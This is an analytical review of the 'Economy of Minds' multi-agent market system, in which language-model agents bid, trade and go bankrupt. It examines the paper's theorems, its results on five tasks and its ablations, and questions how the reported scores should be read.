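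Payments between agents conserve money, but each new agent also receives starting wealth. In the Hayek machine, the parent supplied this wealth. In the pseudocode of *Economy of Minds*, no step deducts it from any agent, so it is new money. The pseudocode also removes agents with zero wealth, so a new agent needs some starting money to survive a task in which it doesn't act.

Baum and Durdanovic found that new money led Hayek's agents to stop cooperating. The replay rule partly protects against this. Suppose a newcomer starts with 10 and, in each task, buys one state for 6 and resells for 2. After two tasks it has lost 8 to other agents and has 2 left. A third loss would bankrupt it, so the program cancels that task's payments and removes the newcomer with its last 2. The other agents gain nothing from the third loss, but they keep the 8.

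Money also leaves through rent, first payments and bankruptcies, so a change in total wealth doesn't show how much the system has earned from its tasks.

Fixed bids cause a further problem when agents take turns. In the early ten-step success, the executor and verifier alternated, and the verifier acted three times. Suppose each role had one agent, with bids of 3 for the planner, 4 for the executor and 5 for the verifier. The verifier would pay 15 for its three turns and receive 7 from selling once to the executor and once to the planner. It would then need at least 8 from the answering agent to avoid a loss. A Hayek3 agent could have bid less at the start and more as the solution neared completion.

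### What do the theorems assume?

The main theorem in *Economy of Minds* concerns one situation that keeps recurring. Let V be what winning there is worth to the best possible agent, including resale, and let ε be the largest amount by which a newcomer outbids its rivals. The highest bid among the agents that keep winning and never go bankrupt then satisfies

V − ε ≤ highest surviving bid ≤ V

An agent that bids more than it earns on average from winning loses money and goes bankrupt, which sets the upper limit on bids. If all the bids are more than ε below V, a good newcomer can enter, make a profit and possibly survive. With enough such newcomers, one eventually survives, which sets the lower limit. An agent that survives while bidding close to V must also earn close to V, so the system eventually chooses a nearly ideal agent.

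The theorem assumes that there is always some chance of creating a nearly ideal agent. Hayek had no such chance on the Rubik's Cube, and the theorem can't show that a language model provides one. The theorem also assumes that average payoffs stay the same over time, but resale prices change whenever the population of agents does. In the accelerator design task, agents earn rewards only by breaking records, so the same action earns less as the records improve.

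The proof also counts only the money an agent makes in that one situation. Suppose an agent bids 6 and wins equally often in two situations, where winning is worth 10 and 4. It gains 4 in the first and loses 2 in the second, so it gets richer despite overbidding in the second. A new specialist that could earn 5 in the second situation would have to bid just over 6, so it would go bankrupt. The worse agent stays in control of the second situation because it earns enough in the first.

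Another theorem compares the auction with an ideal coordinator that always chooses the best agent. If every bid is within β of the agent's Q-value, the auction's loss is at most 2β per step. But a fixed bid can be within β of two Q-values only if they differ by no more than 2β. For the guaranteed loss to shrink to zero, each agent would have to wake up only in situations where its Q-values were nearly equal. The auction can still choose well without accurate bids, since it only needs to rank the agents correctly, but the theorem guarantees little for agents that work at both the start and the end of a task.

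The remaining results on credit assignment assume that the next winner's bid already reflects the value of what follows. *Economy of Minds* also proves that colluding agents will go bankrupt if every part of their group that could survive loses money to outsiders. It acknowledges that a group that avoids such losses could persist or even form a monopoly.

### Results on five tasks

Most of the experiments use "partial" agents, which have a narrow role, a single tool or a strict limit on output. The comparisons include "complete" agents that can do the whole task alone.

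| Task and measure | Language model | Economy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, % correct | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 mean, 57.0 best | 51.9, single agent |
| Mathematics, % correct | Gemma-2-9B | 45.1 after training | 44.3, single agent |
| Scientific research, % correct | Gemini-3-Flash | 8.5 mean, 20.0 best | 1.8 mean, 5.0 best, GEA |
| Accelerator design, lower is better | Gemma-4-31B | 39.3 | 43.1, single agent; 80.2, DOSA |
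| Data-transfer cost, lower is better | GPT-5-mini | 673 mean, 657 best | 930, OpenEvolve |

GEA improves complete agents by letting them share experience. DOSA is an optimization method that doesn't use a language model, and OpenEvolve is a single coding agent that repeatedly modifies a program.

The researchers trained planners, executors and verifiers on 100 competition math problems, from easy to hard. Each agent could write only 64 to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), too few to solve a whole problem. The Llama system's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0%, but the same model scores 51.9% without these limits, according to its official results. Most of the improvement therefore recovered accuracy that the model had lost to the token limits.

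The main results table lists 57.0% as the score "after training", but the ablations list it as the best run, with a mean of 43.9%. John reports only the higher figure. If the mean covers separate training runs, a typical run falls eight points short of the single agent. If it covers checkpoints (copies of the population saved during one run), it includes weak early populations and understates final performance. The second reading is plausible because the training curve ends at about 57%. An earlier website for *Economy of Minds* also puts 3.36 in brackets after the 57.0, which looks like a spread around an average. The claim that the economy beats the single agent depends on which reading is right.

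Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels also rose, from about 10% to about 20% with both models. When training went from hard to easy instead, the final overall score was about 47%.

**Scientific research.** The researchers explicitly took the mean and the best score across checkpoints for this test. It had only 20 open-ended questions, so a score of 20.0% is four correct answers, and GEA's best score is one correct answer.

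The choice of checkpoint can matter a lot. As a rough calculation, if the system's true accuracy stayed at 8.5% and ten checkpoints each answered the 20 questions independently, the chance that at least one would get four or more right is nearly 60%. Comparing the means is fairer, and the economy's mean is higher, at about 1.7 correct answers against 0.4.

**Financial research.** The agents answered questions about company filings, and each had only one of the tools needed. On 20 test questions, the system scored 60% after 30 training tasks, up from 45% at the start. A complete agent scored 45%, and GEA and a debate between partial agents each scored 50%, two questions fewer than the trained system. The figures for the full system differ in the ablations, where its mean score was 52.5% and its best was 65.0%.

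In the accelerator design task, the agents looked for efficient ways to run 24 parts of an image-recognition network on a specialized chip. The score is energy used multiplied by time taken, averaged over the 24 parts, so lower is better. The economy's score was half of DOSA's but only 9% below that of a single agent with the same language model, so most of the improvement over DOSA may come from the language model. The economy's agents repeatedly found a design that keeps partial results in fast memory, although this design appeared in neither the prompts nor the rewards.

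In the Cloudcast task, agents edit a program that sends data between cloud providers. The starting program costs 1,035, and each episode continues from the last program that passed verification. According to the project website for *Economy of Minds*, the economy's programs cost an average of 673 over three attempts, and the best cost 657, although the ablations list 673 as the best. A cost of 673 is 28% below OpenEvolve's 930.

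The economy ran for 30 episodes and OpenEvolve for 300 iterations, but an episode contains many actions. The ten episodes listed in the appendix average 10.7 steps, so 30 similar episodes would take about 320 steps.

### Do the gains come from the market?

The ablations change or remove one part of the system at a time.

| Task | Change | Mean (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | none | 43.9 | 57.0 |
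| Mathematics | ten times the rent | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Mathematics | one fifth of the reward | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| Mathematics | four times the reward | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| Financial research | none | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Financial research | no auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Financial research | no exploration | 26.0 | 40.0 |
| Financial research | no exploitation | 33.5 | 60.0 |

In mathematics, every change lowered the mean, but only by two to five points, and the table doesn't show how much the results normally vary. A tenfold rise in rent lowered the mean by about two points, whereas Hayek3's economy nearly collapsed when its computing tax rose tenfold. The new system may be more robust, or its performance may depend less on the economy.

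The financial results point towards the second explanation. Removing the auction lowered the mean score by 4.5 points, about one question in 20. Removing exploration lowered it by 26.5 points, and removing exploitation lowered it by 19. Exploration and exploitation both produce new prompts, so rewriting prompts seems to matter much more than using bids to decide who acts.

The market could still have a larger role, because wealth also decides which agents the program copies. A test of that role would keep the prompt rewriting but choose parents at random, or by how often they took part in successful tasks. None of the reported comparisons does this. GEA improves without a market, but its agents have every tool, so it differs from the economy in two ways. On Cloudcast, taking the best of many attempts by a multi-agent system reduced the cost only to 999, but that system had neither a market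 nor prompt evolution.

Another experiment on the financial task added a generalist with all four tools. The program briefly made more copies of it, but only one was left by the end, while some groups of specialists had grown to between five and eight agents. *Economy of Minds* concludes that the market rewards agents whose prompts deal precisely with a narrow job. The bidding rule could also explain this result. A generalist is active in many situations and pays the same price in all of them, so it overpays wherever its action is worth less than its bid. An agent with one narrow job rarely has this problem. A run with bids that can vary by situation would help separate the two explanations.

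The comparisons also don't give every method the same amount of computation. At each step, the model runs a wake-up prompt for every agent before one of them acts. With 14 agents, even the three-step solution to the protein problem could take up to 45 model calls. John writes that the researchers plan to compare a larger group of agents against both a better-trained model and a single model given more computation per problem, all on equal computing budgets.
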